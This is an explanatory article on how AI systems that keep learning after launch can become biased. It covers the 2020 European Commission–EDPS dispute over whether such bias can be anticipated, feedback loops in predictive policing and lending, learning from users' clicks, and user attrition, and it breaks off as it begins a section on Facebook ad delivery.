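# Bias in AI systems that learn during operation: whether it can be anticipated and how to monitor it

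## What is learning during operation, and what is the dispute about the bias it produces?

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems keep changing after release. A video service adjusts its suggestions to what viewers watched last night, a bank refits its credit model to last year's loans, and a chat assistant keeps notes on the person who uses it. Learning during operation is any change in a system's behaviour after launch that comes from data gathered in use. Bias here means a systematic and unjustified difference in how a system treats groups of people, or in how often it errs about them. A system that passed its tests at launch can become biased later by learning a discriminatory pattern from its users or from the results of its own decisions.

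In 2020, two European Union (EU) bodies disagreed about whether developers can anticipate such bias. The European Commission, the EU's executive, wrote in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a consultation on options for regulating AI, that bias of this kind need not come from a flaw in the system's design. Four months later, the European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2020), the independent authority that oversees how EU institutions handle personal data and advises on new laws, disagreed in a formal opinion. The answer matters because testing before launch cannot reliably catch a bias that nobody could have foreseen, and a developer who could not have foreseen it can more easily defend against a charge of carelessness.

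### How a model learns a correlation

A machine-learning model is, roughly, a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The developer feeds in past cases with known outcomes, the model produces a guess for each one, and a procedure called the learning rule shifts the weights slightly to bring the next guess closer. After many rounds, the weights reflect whatever patterns in the data improved the guesses. The European Commission similarly wrote that algorithms infer patterns from data to determine which actions will achieve a given goal, and that they may keep learning while in use.

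Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past loans. In one postcode, 40 of 200 borrowers (20%) failed to repay, compared with 80 of 800 (10%) elsewhere. A model trained on these records will normally give the postcode some weight, because that improves its predictions. The records don't include the reason for the gap. A factory may have closed there, or the lender may have charged people in that postcode higher interest, but the model would give the postcode the same weight in either case. If most of the residents belong to one ethnic minority, the postcode becomes a proxy, meaning permitted data that stands in for a protected characteristic (a trait, such as ethnic origin, sex or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination). Even if the lender deletes every mention of ethnicity, the model will still score the minority lower on average.

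The system learns by the same calculations after launch as before, but from data gathered differently. Before launch, the developer chose the records and could inspect them. Data from use come from whichever people happen to encounter the system, and depend partly on the system's earlier decisions.

### Frozen systems and systems that learn in use

In a frozen system, the rules stay fixed after launch until the developer releases a new version. Airport face-matching gates typically work this way, applying the same rules to the ten-thousandth traveller as to the first. A frozen system can be badly biased, and its errors can grow if the mix of people it is used on changes. But because the rules stay the same, a test at launch covered the rules that are still in use.

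In online learning, a system's weights change after each new example or small batch of examples. Shopping and video feeds that rearrange themselves within minutes of a few clicks are a familiar case. Strictly speaking, such a system has no settled version to test, so a test of one snapshot can't give assurance about later versions.

Periodic retraining is slower and easier to supervise. For example, an email provider collects the messages its users marked as spam, periodically retrains the filter on them, and replaces the old filter with the new one. The filter does not change between replacements, and the provider could check each new version for bias before it goes live.

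An AI system can remember individual users without changing the model's weights, which are the same for everyone. A chat assistant stores notes from earlier conversations (this user is vegetarian, works nights, has a daughter at university), and the software adds the relevant notes to the model's input along with the next question. Two people who ask the same question may then get different answers, and one person may get different answers at different times. This counts as learning during operation because data from use change what the system does. If the notes reveal or hint at a user's religion, sex or health, the answers can vary with those too.

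No official statistics classify AI systems by how they learn, so how common each of these is in 2026 is a matter of judgement. Periodic retraining is probably the most common by far, because it is the ordinary way to maintain a spam filter, a fraud detector or a credit score. Continuous updating in the strict sense is rarer and is used mostly in advertising, feeds and recommendations, though these reach an enormous number of people. Memory is the newest of these. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all added it to their chat assistants by the end of 2025, and it is now a normal feature of such products. The large models behind the assistants generally do not change their weights while people talk to them. Developers may use some of the conversations to train a later model, which amounts to periodic retraining on a slow cycle.

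In 2020, the Future of Life Institute, a US-based non-profit that works on the governance of new technologies, wrote that "continual self-learning AI systems" were "not particularly common" in Europe or elsewhere, but expected them to spread. The term, used in *Additional Comments on the “White Paper”*, its response to the European Commission, covered both ongoing learning and learning in periodic batches. Under such a wide definition, the remark seems to understate how common these systems were even in 2020, when advertising and recommendation services already learned from clicks. It fits household and office products better.

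In the same response, the Future of Life Institute distinguished systems by where the learning accumulates. In a centralised system, one model learns from all users and serves them all. The Institute's example is a voice assistant, where a single networked model learns from what customers say to any of the devices and the producer can watch that model as it changes. In a decentralised system, each copy learns alone. The example is a hypothetical cleaning robot. All the robots start with similar training, but a customer may disconnect one from the cloud for privacy or security. That robot goes on learning the layout of its own office and how long to leave a half-full coffee cup on the counter. Over time, the producer has many different models in use and can see little of what any of them has learned.

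A central model that picks up a discriminatory pattern can apply it to every user at once, but the producer also has the decisions in one place and can compare groups across thousands of cases. A robot or device that drifts on its own may mistreat only a few people, so an inspector can learn almost nothing by comparing rates between groups. Assistants with memory combine the two arrangements because all users share the same weights but each user has separate notes, though the company usually holds both.

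### What counts as bias, in numbers

The simplest measure of bias is the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and a screening system invites 100 of the men and 80 of the women to an interview. The selection rates are 20% and 16%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives a ratio of 0.8, where 1 would mean equal rates. The hiring guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978 took a ratio below four fifths as evidence of adverse impact, so this employer's ratio is exactly at the threshold.

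The ratio depends on which outcome is counted. 80% of the men and 84% of the women were rejected, and the ratio of those rates is 1.05, which looks harmless. A low ratio is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove bias, because bias requires that the difference be unjustified. If the job requires a licence that more of the men held, part of the gap may be justified.

Error rates measure how often the system misjudges people in each group. A system with equal selection rates can have unequal error rates. For example, a lender might have 100 applicants from group A, of whom 50 would repay a loan, and 100 from group B, of whom 30 would. The table compares two policies. Under the equal-shares policy, the lender ranks the applicants in each group by risk without mistakes and approves the 40 least risky. Under the perfect-prediction policy, it approves exactly those who would repay.

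| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 50 | 30 |
| **Equal shares:** approved | 40 | 40 |
| Good borrowers refused | 10 of 50 (20%) | 0 of 30 (0%) |
| Bad risks approved | 0 of 50 (0%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| **Perfect prediction:** approved | 50 | 30 |
| Good borrowers refused | 0 | 0 |
| Bad risks approved | 0 | 0 |

Approving equal shares of both groups gives a selection ratio of 1, but a creditworthy member of group A then has a one-in-five chance of refusal, while a creditworthy member of group B has none. Perfect prediction makes no errors but gives a selection ratio of 0.6.

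A line of algebra shows that the clash is general. Let *p* be the share of a group who would repay, *t* the share of those good borrowers whom the lender approves, and *f* the share of the bad risks whom it approves. The group's selection rate is then

*s* = *p* · *t* + (1 − *p*) · *f*.

If the lender errs equally often in both groups, *t* and *f* are the same for each, and subtracting one selection rate from the other leaves

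*s*(A) − *s*(B) = (*p*(A) − *p*(B)) · (*t* − *f*).

The right-hand side is zero only if the groups repay at the same rate or if *t* equals *f*. If *t* equals *f*, the lender approves good and bad risks equally often, so its model is useless. A developer must therefore choose which equality to aim for whenever the underlying rates differ and the model has any skill. If the system will keep changing after launch, it makes sense to choose beforehand, because the system can become biased by one measure but not the other.

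The European Commission gave an example of each sort of bias, without separating the standards. Algorithms that predict reoffending can give different probabilities for women and men, or for nationals and foreigners, as a study of juvenile justice in Catalonia had found. Some facial-analysis programs made few errors in determining the gender of lighter-skinned men but many with darker-skinned women. Both examples concern models that had finished their training. The Commission discussed bias that a system learns in use a few lines later, but gave no example of it.

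### The Commission's sentence and the EDPS's reply

The disputed sentence closes a short passage on discrimination. The Commission first names two sources of risk: flaws in a system's overall design, and data whose bias nobody corrected, as when a system trained mainly on men works less well for women. It concedes that human decisions are biased too, but says the same bias in an AI system could affect far more people, without the social controls that govern human behaviour. It adds that this can also happen when the system "learns" while in operation. In the disputed sentence, the Commission then says that "in such cases, where the outcome could not have been prevented or anticipated" during design, the danger comes from the practical effects of correlations or patterns that the system finds in a large body of data, and not from "a flaw in the original design".

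The meaning of the Commission's sentence depends largely on the word "where". Read narrowly, the Commission claimed only that some outcomes of learning during operation cannot be foreseen at the design phase, and that the risk in those cases does not stem from a design flaw. It made no claim about other cases, if any exist, in which the developer could have foreseen the outcome. This is a fairly modest claim, since many people would say that a harm nobody could have anticipated or prevented is, almost by definition, not a design mistake.

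Read broadly, the clause means that when a system learns during operation, the risk never stems from the design, since nobody could have prevented or anticipated the outcome at the design stage. A single well-documented case of foreseeable bias would refute that claim.

The English wording allows both readings, though the comma before "where" favours the broad one, because careful writers put a comma there when the clause merely adds information. The European Commission also published the White Paper in 22 other languages, and the German version favours the other reading. It states that the risks do not result from errors in the original design "wenn" ("if" or "when") nobody could have prevented or foreseen this in the design phase. A translation of a policy paper does not settle any question of law, but it is evidence that somebody who worked closely on the official text read the sentence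 as a conditional.

Other parts of the White Paper also fit the narrow reading better. The European Commission wrote that the behaviour of AI products is "largely defined and constrained by its developers", and that humans determine the goals a system should optimise for. It would be odd to hold that view and also think that design never affects what a system learns later. The Commission also expected systems to change and expected somebody to keep checking them. It noted that some systems evolve and learn from experience and "may require repeated assessments" over their lifetime. It counted the changing functionality of AI systems among the weak points of existing law, because software updates and machine learning can create risks that were absent when a product reached the market, while the safety rules of the time applied mainly to risks present at that moment.

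The EDPS nevertheless answered the broad reading. In paragraph 22 of its Opinion 4/2020, it agreed that bias could affect systems that learn during their operation, then quoted the Commission. It introduced the quotation in its own words, with the phrase about a system that "learns" while in operation, and began quoting only at "the outcome could not have been prevented". It replaced the words "In such cases, where" with three dots, removing the only grammatical sign that the claim might be conditional. Somebody who reads only the opinion will conclude that, in the Commission's view, no one can ever anticipate bias learned in use. The English text allows that reading, but it also allows a conditional one, which the shortened quotation rules out.

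The EDPS objects that developers should take account, at the design stage, of potential bias in the training data and, where applicable, in the data from operation. It adds that bias "can and must be measured and corrected" both during development and once the application is running. Only the first point bears directly on whether bias can be anticipated, since a bias that nobody expected can still be measured. For example, a lender who never expected a gap between two groups can find it in the monthly approvals and close it. So the EDPS could be right about measuring and correcting bias even if the Commission was right, on the narrow reading, that some outcomes cannot be anticipated.

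The EDPS also gave too little support for the word "can". Its only reference for the sentence was a newspaper report on Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist language from Twitter users in 2016. Tay is good evidence that a system can learn bias in use, but it provides little evidence that developers can measure and correct that bias while the system runs.

The two bodies similarly disagreed about changing functionality. The EDPS replied that this risk is neither new nor exclusive to AI, and regretted that the Commission had not explained why upgrades to AI systems raise compliance problems that upgrades to other software do not. This criticism is fair for ordinary updates and periodic retraining, where a developer chooses to release a new version. It is weaker for continuous updating, where the system changes without anyone making that choice.

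On the narrow reading, the main question is factual: how much of the bias that systems learn in use could a competent developer have anticipated? Neither the Commission nor the EDPS gave an estimate. The other question is one of principle, whether an unforeseen result can still count as a design flaw when the developer chose to let the system learn from whatever data it encountered.

### What others asked the Commission to do

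The European Commission's *Public consultation on the AI White Paper* (2020) reports the results of a consultation that ran from 19 February to 14 June 2020 and drew 1,215 contributions through an online survey. To make sure that AI is trustworthy, 62% of respondents supported combining checks before and after a product reaches the market, and only 3% wanted checks solely afterwards. Most respondents (77%) agreed that safety law should consider a risk assessment procedure for products that undergo important changes during their lifetime. In free-text answers, some argued that AI requires continuous assessment, and some called for a specialised agency for continuously learning AI. Respondents were self-selected, and the question about changing products concerned safety in general and did not mention discrimination. The answers show support for supervision after launch, but not which side respondents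 would have taken over paragraph 22.

The longer submissions disagreed about how much to rely on assessment before launch. Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020), a group of academics led from Cambridge, relied mainly on it in *Response to the European Commission’s consultation on AI*. They argued that independent testing centres should examine high-risk systems before release, because companies should not assess their own systems. They would add market surveillance and enforcement after release, and named software updates and "systems that keep learning during operation" as cases for it. They also wanted safety and security tests at suitable intervals after launch, and records of incidents such as unexpected behaviour.

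The Future of Life Institute went further on systems that learn, proposing that they be reassessed after a period that officials would set case by case. The period would depend on how much new data the system takes in, how closely its surroundings resemble those of its training, and whether someone is likely to manipulate it. The Institute admitted that reassessment is difficult when copies of a system diverge, because there is no longer one model to assess and each copy may hold a customer's private data. It suggested that a producer could make anonymous audits of a random sample of copies a condition of sale, or that responsibility for safety could pass explicitly to the customer in high-risk uses. It also wanted producers to have a duty to monitor their systems in the field, modelled on the EU's scheme for reporting suspected side effects of medicines, and argued that they should in general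 stay liable for harm caused by what their systems learn.

The European Economic and Social Committee represents employers, workers and civil society and advises on EU law-making. Its opinion *White paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), adopted with no votes against, accepted the need for testing but expressed the fear that a "one-off (or even a regularly repeated)" assessment before release would not suffice. The Committee asked for a continuous approach that looks at the organisations and people around a system as well as the software. The opinion is more explicit about who should take part, from trade unions to academics, than about what they would measure or how often. The Committee's rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, had co-written a somewhat more concrete proposal that February. In *First analysis of the EU whitepaper on AI*, Dignum, Muller and Theodorou (2020) called for audits of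 algorithms and their output to reveal biases, and for continuous monitoring to limit the damage.

Both texts also raise an objection that applies to the Commission's sentence, although neither mentions that sentence. The European Economic and Social Committee complained that the Commission looked for bias only in data, when the design of any artefact is an accumulation of biased choices, from the inputs it considers to the goals it optimises for. Dignum and colleagues gave the example of a fraud detector, whose makers may design it only to find as many potential fraudsters as possible, or also to avoid flagging innocent people. Developers make such choices at design time, which covers everything they decide before launch, including what the system may learn from in use. These choices therefore still influence a correlation that the system finds two years later.

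## How can a system learn to discriminate after it is launched?

Discrimination can develop after launch because the data a system gathers in use depend partly on its own earlier decisions and on how people react to them. This can happen in at least four ways. A system may collect data mainly where it has already looked, learn outcomes only for the people it selected, pick up its users' preferences, or drive away the people it serves badly. One product can do several of these at once, but the distinction matters because extra data would fix only some of them.

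### Allocation loops: the example of policing

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where patrols should go. Officers record the crimes they find there, and the software uses those records to make its next suggestions. Where districts differ in ethnic make-up, an unjustified difference in how heavily they are patrolled is also a difference in how ethnic groups are policed.

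Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but when the software starts, the police happen to have 11 recorded incidents in the first and 10 in the second. Each day the only patrol goes to the district with more recorded incidents, and it finds a new one every second day on average. It starts in the first district and returns every day, because that district keeps the higher record whether or not the patrol finds anything. The second district's record can't change, because nobody is there to add to it. After 100 days the records stand at about 61 and 10, and the first district's share of recorded crime has risen from 52% to 86%. After a year it would be about 95%.

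Every new entry in that record is true, but the record is misleading because it leaves out the 50 or so incidents that a patrol would have found in the second district over the same 100 days.

The small initial difference can come from almost anything. *FairSense* (2025), a paper on the long-term fairness of machine-learning systems, gives the examples of a short-lived rise in crime and an inaccurate prediction. In 2022, Chapman, Grylls and colleagues reported that policing algorithms produced biased feedback loops even from completely random crime data. They attributed this to the choice of model, but Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* that the simulated police went only to the ten top-ranked areas. Hotspots would have formed under any ranking, so the shortage of patrols may explain the result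 as well as the algorithm does.

A less extreme rule than always sending the patrol to the top of the list is to give each district a chance of a patrol equal to its share of the records. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled this rule in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour per district and one ball per recorded incident. Each day, the colour of a ball drawn at random determines which district gets the patrol. The ball then goes back into the urn, along with a second ball of the same colour if the patrol finds a crime.

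When the two districts have equal crime, the share of each colour eventually settles at a value that depends on chance and the starting counts. This final share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are those counts. For 11 and 10 balls, the distribution centres on 52%, and about two thirds of the draws fall between 42% and 63%. Under this rule, the gap does not grow on average, but further patrols do not bring the share back to 50%. If the urn starts at 90 and 10 after years of unequal policing, the final share will be close to 90%, even though the districts are identical. A patrol that chose its district by tossing a fair coin would find that the two have equal crime.

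The result is more drastic when true crime rates differ slightly. Let a patrol find a crime on 10% of its visits to district A and on 11% of its visits to district B. If *n*(A) and *n*(B) are the current records, the chance that the next new ball belongs to A is

0.10 · *n*(A) / (0.10 · *n*(A) + 0.11 · *n*(B)).

B's record therefore grows by a slightly larger percentage than A's, and the difference compounds. Ensign and colleagues proved that B's share approaches 100%. Under their standard of fairness, which allocates police in proportion to crime, B would get 52.4%.

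The proof establishes where the urn ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. On the urn's average course, by the time A's record has grown by a factor *g*, B's has grown by about *g* to the power 1.1. If the two records start equal, B's is therefore twice as large as A's only when *g* reaches 2 to the power 10, or 1,024. If each district began with ten records, that would take about 30,000 incidents and roughly 800 years of daily patrols. Over any period that a police force plans for, luck would matter more than the one-point difference in crime.

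Patrols concentrate in one area faster when crime rates differ more between areas and when the system uses a shorter window of past records. PredPol, a widely used product of the time, trained on a limited window of recent records. To imitate this, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball in the urn a 1% chance of disappearing every round. They used drug-crime estimates for two areas of Oakland, California, with 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. The busier area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but in simulations lasting 1,000 days, its share converged to 100%.

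Crimes that residents report can weaken the loop, because they enter the record no matter where police patrol. Ensign and colleagues derived a formula for a mixture of reported crimes and crimes that patrols discover. With equal weight on both, district B in the 10% and 11% example ends with 53.6% of the patrols, close to the correct 52.4%. The busier of the two Oakland areas gets about 60% when it should get 56.7%. These distortions are small compared with one area getting all the patrols, but the formula assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere. Semsar and colleagues describe an earlier simulation of policing in Bogotá, by other researchers, that used only victims' reports and predicted too few hotspots in districts where people report a smaller share of crimes.

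### The Oakland simulation and evidence from real police forces

The Oakland data came from *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), the best-known study of the problem. Lum and Isaac compared police drug records with an estimate of where drug users lived, built from a national health survey and a simulated population matching the city's. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but drug arrests were about 200 times more frequent in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere. They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. The algorithm would have directed police towards Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents.

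The disparity in that last figure came entirely from the history that the police had supplied, because the predictions in that run had no influence on the records. People often mistakenly cite the figure as the effect of a feedback loop. Lum and Isaac tested the effect of feedback separately by adding 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police, and feeding the extra crimes back in. The gap in predicted crime rates between targeted areas and the rest then kept widening, compared with the run without feedback. The 20% was an assumption about how officers behave, which the study could not check.

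PredPol's defenders objected that the company used crime reports instead of arrests and made no predictions about drugs. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum replied that the Oakland file also contained drug incidents that had not led to an arrest. Lum added that the loop would appear even if the drug-use estimates were wrong, because it depends only on patrols finding extra crime. That is correct, so the main issue is how real patrols behave.

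Evidence on real patrols is mixed. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day, officers received a map of target areas drawn by either the algorithm or a human analyst, without knowing which. The ethnic mix of those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's target areas as in the analysts', roughly in line with the higher crime in the algorithm's areas.

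The trial is reassuring about the short run. But the algorithm used reported burglaries and car thefts, which are less prone to the feedback loop than drug offences, and it was compared with analysts whose own choices may have been biased. The trial also switched between methods from day to day, so it could not show how months of uninterrupted use would affect the records. Brantingham and Mohler, who had helped develop the algorithm, warned that the result might not hold for arrests or for offences where officers have more discretion.

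The Markup, a US news organisation that investigates technology, obtained arrest records from 11 places that used PredPol. Arrest rates in an area were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime there at the time. If predictions do not change what officers record, the feedback loop is incomplete.

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, found the link in one large US jurisdiction, though it did not always run in the expected direction. In November 2019 the jurisdiction changed the list of crimes behind its daily predictions. The software kept calculating the old target areas without showing them to officers, so Jabri could compare areas of similar risk that had or had not received extra patrols. The patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 target areas, and they appeared to increase recorded traffic incidents.

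This suggests that whether the loop runs away depends on the type of crime. If a patrol deters burglaries, recorded burglaries fall and the software becomes less likely to send police back. If a patrol mostly uncovers offences that would otherwise go unrecorded, such as drug possession or driving violations, recorded offences rise and the software becomes more likely to do so. Developers can therefore influence this by choosing which crimes to include. But avoiding a runaway loop does not guarantee fairness. Jabri also found that the patrols widened the gap between Black and white people in arrests for serious violence, because arrests of white people fell.

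The most detailed recent study, by Semsar and colleagues, used real crime records from Baltimore to simulate 300 days of patrols. It compared PredPol's algorithm with hot-spot policing, an older practice that maps where recent crimes cluster. In all eight scenarios, PredPol's patrols became less equally spread across neighbourhoods. The racial gap widened in four scenarios when measured by each group's share of police, and in six when measured by police relative to crime. PredPol's patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when the simulation used only assault records, but mostly towards white ones when it included all crimes. Hot-spot policing also produced feedback loops. PredPol was the fairer of the two on average, although its bias grew faster on most measures.

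Those simulations assumed that patrols do not deter crime, which Jabri's results contradict, and that residents everywhere report crime equally often. Few studies have directly measured a whole loop in a live system, from prediction to patrol to record to new prediction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a survey from October 2026, still uses predictive policing as its documented case of feedback bias and dates it to 2016 and 2018, when the Oakland simulation and the urn model were published. Both show how a loop would work, but they did not follow an actual police force.

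### Partial feedback: the example of lending

A lender can learn whether people repay only by lending to them. Learning only from selected cases in this way is called partial feedback. It resembles the policing loop, but it can create a gap between groups even when the starting data is unbiased and each group has received the same amount of attention.

If a lender stops lending to any group whose observed repayment rate falls below 75%, small groups are more likely than large ones to be excluded by chance, even if all groups repay at the same true rate. A real lender would rarely apply such a rule openly to an ethnic group, but a model can do much the same through postcodes. Suppose every group truly repays 80% of its loans, so none deserves exclusion. A group with 20 past loans has an expected 16 repayments, and the lender cuts it off if it sees 14 or fewer, which happens by chance about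 one time in five. A group with 200 past loans is cut off at 149 or fewer, which happens less than one time in twenty.

Regular retraining increases the risk that a group will be excluded by chance. If the lender looks only at each year's new loans, and the groups take 20 and 200 loans a year, the probability of exclusion at some point within five years is about two in three for the small group and about one in six for the large group.

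Exclusion also lasts, because once the lender underestimates how reliably a group repays and stops lending to it, there are no new loans to reveal the mistake. The wrong estimate can then survive any number of retraining rounds, and the lender's statistics may even look excellent, because they cover only the people it accepted. An overestimate is easier to correct, since the lender keeps lending, sees more defaults than it expected, and lowers the estimate.

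The problem is somewhat less severe in real credit markets than in this example, because other lenders may go on serving the group and credit bureaus may pass on some of the resulting records. Models also usually assess individuals rather than reject whole groups, so a few members still get loans. A few such exceptions were eventually enough to correct the model in a simulation in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023). The simulated website learned whether users were interested in an item only when it had recommended the item to them. Its predictions quickly became accurate for the more interested group but stayed poor for the other group much longer. They eventually improved because random noise led the site to recommend the item to a few people in the second group. A model that gets only partial feedback can therefore recover,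 but applicants may be wrongly refused loans in the meantime.

Lenders can also influence the outcomes they learn from. Pagan and colleagues give the example of an applicant who is charged a higher interest rate because a model rates them as risky. The extra cost makes default more likely. If the applicant defaults, the model's next training set includes a default that appears to confirm its assessment. The lender has complete data on this borrower but no record of what would have happened at a lower rate.

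The same difficulty arises wherever a decision determines whether anybody sees the result. Employers learn how well applicants work only by hiring them, and courts learn whether prisoners reoffend only by releasing them. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), a study of software for sorting complaints to New York City's authorities, warns that a model retrained on the complaints it escalated could gradually reduce coverage of areas with few escalations. The study predicted this effect from the system's structure and did not observe it in operation.

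### Learning from users' reactions

Many systems learn from what users click, buy, rate or ignore. Even when this data is plentiful and accurate, the system can learn to discriminate, because some users prefer not to deal with certain groups.

Suppose a website ranks private tutors by how likely a visitor is to click on them. When tutors appear in equally good positions, visitors click on 10% of the profiles with names typical of the majority and on 8% of equally qualified profiles with names typical of a minority. Each click raises the weight of the chosen profile's features, and the weight of a profile's features falls when visitors pass over it. The learning rule cannot distinguish a click that reflects prejudice from one that reflects a better lesson plan, so a first language, a district or a foreign degree can become a proxy for ethnicity even though the site holds no data on it.

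The site now moves the minority tutors down the page. Suppose visitors look at the lower half only half as often. The minority tutors' click rate falls from 8% to 4%, while the tutors at the top keep their 10%. If the site retrains on these figures without allowing for position, the ratio it learns between the groups drops from 0.8 to 0.4, although no visitor has become more prejudiced.

A careful developer can correct for position and recover the original 8%. This removes the exaggeration but leaves the ranking in place, since 8% is still lower than 10%. With partial feedback, better data would show the lender that it was wrong about the group, but here it would only measure the visitors' prejudice more precisely. The remedy has to be a different goal for the system or a limit on how it may use that measurement.

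Deleting the protected characteristic fails here for the same reason as with the lender's postcodes. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) calls this approach "fairness through unawareness". In a system that learns in use, a feature that was harmless at launch may also become a proxy later, when a new group of customers arrives or when users' reactions to it change.

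A system can affect the reactions it learns from even when nobody is prejudiced. Pagan and colleagues simulated a site where recommending an item raised the chance of a click by 20% and not recommending it lowered the chance by 20%. The retrained model did not separate this influence from real interest. On a scale from 0 to 1, it ended up overestimating the keener group's interest by about 0.2 and underestimating the other group's by about as much. In a related simulation, recommendations changed what users actually liked, and the initial difference between two groups' tastes grew.

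Lum and Isaac describe a real case of such self-influence, though it didn't involve discrimination. Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from people's searches, overestimated cases from 2011 to 2014. Many people attributed this to changes in Google's search suggestions, which had begun to offer flu-related queries to people who didn't have flu and so altered the data Flu Trends used. Facebook's ad delivery system is the best-documented commercial example of discrimination learned from users' reactions.

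### Loss of poorly served users

Speech recognition tends to make more errors with accents that are rare in its training data. People whose speech it often gets wrong may stop using it, which leaves even fewer recordings of their accent for training the next model. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, worked out when this decline leads to further decline.

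Their model moves in rounds. In each round a group's users meet the current system, some of them leave, and new users arrive. The number in the next round is

*new total* = *old total* × *share who stay* + *new arrivals*.

In the simplest version of the model, the share of users who stay each round is 1 minus the error rate, so a group's size stops changing when it equals the number of arrivals per round divided by the error rate. With 1,000 arrivals a round, a group settles at 20,000 users if the error rate is 5% and at 10,000 if it is 10%. Two groups with these error rates and equal arrivals therefore end up as two thirds and one third of the users, only because the system's error rate is higher for one of them.

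When members of a small group leave because a system makes more errors for them, retraining makes the problem worse. The usual learning rule minimises the average error over all current users, so a group that supplies a third of the data has a third of the influence. Retraining will therefore make the model less accurate for the small group if that improves its accuracy for the large group enough to lower the average error. The small group's error rate then rises, more of its members leave, and its influence shrinks again.

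A system can learn to discriminate even if it is about equally accurate for every group at launch. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated such a case with two groups of equal size, where testing the first model would not have revealed a problem. Random variation meant that one group lost slightly more users than the other in some rounds, and each retrained model shifted slightly further in favour of the group that had kept more users. After 500 rounds, the shrinking group supplied almost none of the data and had high error rates.

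They also gave a condition for when a fair starting point is unstable. It compares how much one group loses when the model shifts towards the other group with how strongly users react to errors. In their smallest example, half the users want the answer −1 and half want +1, and the model must give everyone the same number. It chooses the average, 0, so everyone is equally dissatisfied. A user's penalty is the squared distance between the model's answer and the answer they want, and the share of users who stay is *e* to the power of minus the penalty.

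If the +1 group reaches 52% by chance, the average moves to 0.04. The penalty falls to 0.92 for the +1 group and rises to 1.08 for the other, so 39.8% of the first group stay but only 33.9% of the second. With equal arrivals, the +1 group's share in the next round is about 52.2%. Each round's change is tiny but in the same direction, so the model drifts towards serving only one group.

The loop depends on three conditions that often fail. The groups' needs must conflict, but a large speech model may learn a second accent without getting worse at the first. The developer must retrain on data from current users. People must also be free to stop using the system, which someone applying for a state benefit can hardly do. When all three conditions hold, a company may see the result as an improvement, because the average satisfaction of its remaining users rises.

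The decline can also continue if the system uses the wrong measure of fairness. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) shows that decisions that look fair in every round can still shrink a group over time. The measure has to equalise whatever makes people leave across groups. For example, if users leave because of errors, equal selection rates may not keep them.

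### Which loops need a learning system?

Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on these effects and sorted feedback loops by what a decision changes. It may change who turns up next time, what people are like, what is recorded about them, the outcome the model predicts, or the data the developer uses to train the next model. The table gives their name for each loop and what happens if the system is frozen.

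| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | If the system is frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who applies or stays | Misunderstood speakers give up a voice assistant | People still leave, but the model gets no worse for those who remain |
| Individual | People's real characteristics | Recommended articles shift a reader's opinions | The loop still runs |
| Feature | The recorded facts about people | Repaying a loan raises a credit score | The loop still runs if the model reads the updated record |
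| Outcome | The result itself | A high interest rate causes a default | The harm still occurs, but the model does not learn from it |
| ML model | Which cases enter the training data | Only approved borrowers produce repayment data | No loop |

Partial feedback is the clearest case of an ML model loop. Losing poorly served users is a sampling loop, which does much more harm when the system is then retrained. Learning from users' reactions does not fit a single category in the table. If visitors click the same way whatever the site shows them, its decisions do not change the data, so it can learn their prejudice without any loop. Once its ranking affects clicks, click histories or tastes, it creates an outcome, feature or individual loop, respectively.

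Policing is harder to classify. Pagan and colleagues count it as an ML model loop because police register crime only where they patrol. But in the example of the two districts, the record changed while the rule "go where the record is higher" stayed the same. A police force could produce the same result with a paper map and pins, and the hot-spot maps in the Baltimore study came close to doing so. The loop needs new records from use, which makes it learning during operation in the broad sense, but it doesn't need an algorithm that rewrites its own formula. If the force froze the record at launch, patrols would keep returning to the first district because of its one extra incident. The unequal treatment would persist, but the recorded gap would not grow.

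Feedback can also reduce bias. In another of the simulations by Pagan and colleagues, a site initially underestimated one group's interest in an item by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error shrank to almost nothing as the site recorded what members of that group clicked on, whereas freezing the system at launch would have preserved it.

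## What does the record of Facebook's advertising system show?

Facebook's advertising system decides who sees each ad partly by using people's past reactions to predict who will react to it. Outside researchers have audited the system, the US government has sued over it, and two European equality bodies have ruled against it. Its owner, Meta (called Facebook until 2021), has built a correction that works while ads are running.

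### How an auction can skew an audience

An employer who buys a job ad chooses an audience, such as all adults in one state, and a budget. Whenever someone in that audience opens the app and there is space for an ad, Facebook holds an instant auction among the ads aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

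*total value* = *advertiser's bid* × *estimated action rate* + *ad quality score*.

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a given user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. Facebook's software usually sets the bid as well, within the advertiser's budget.

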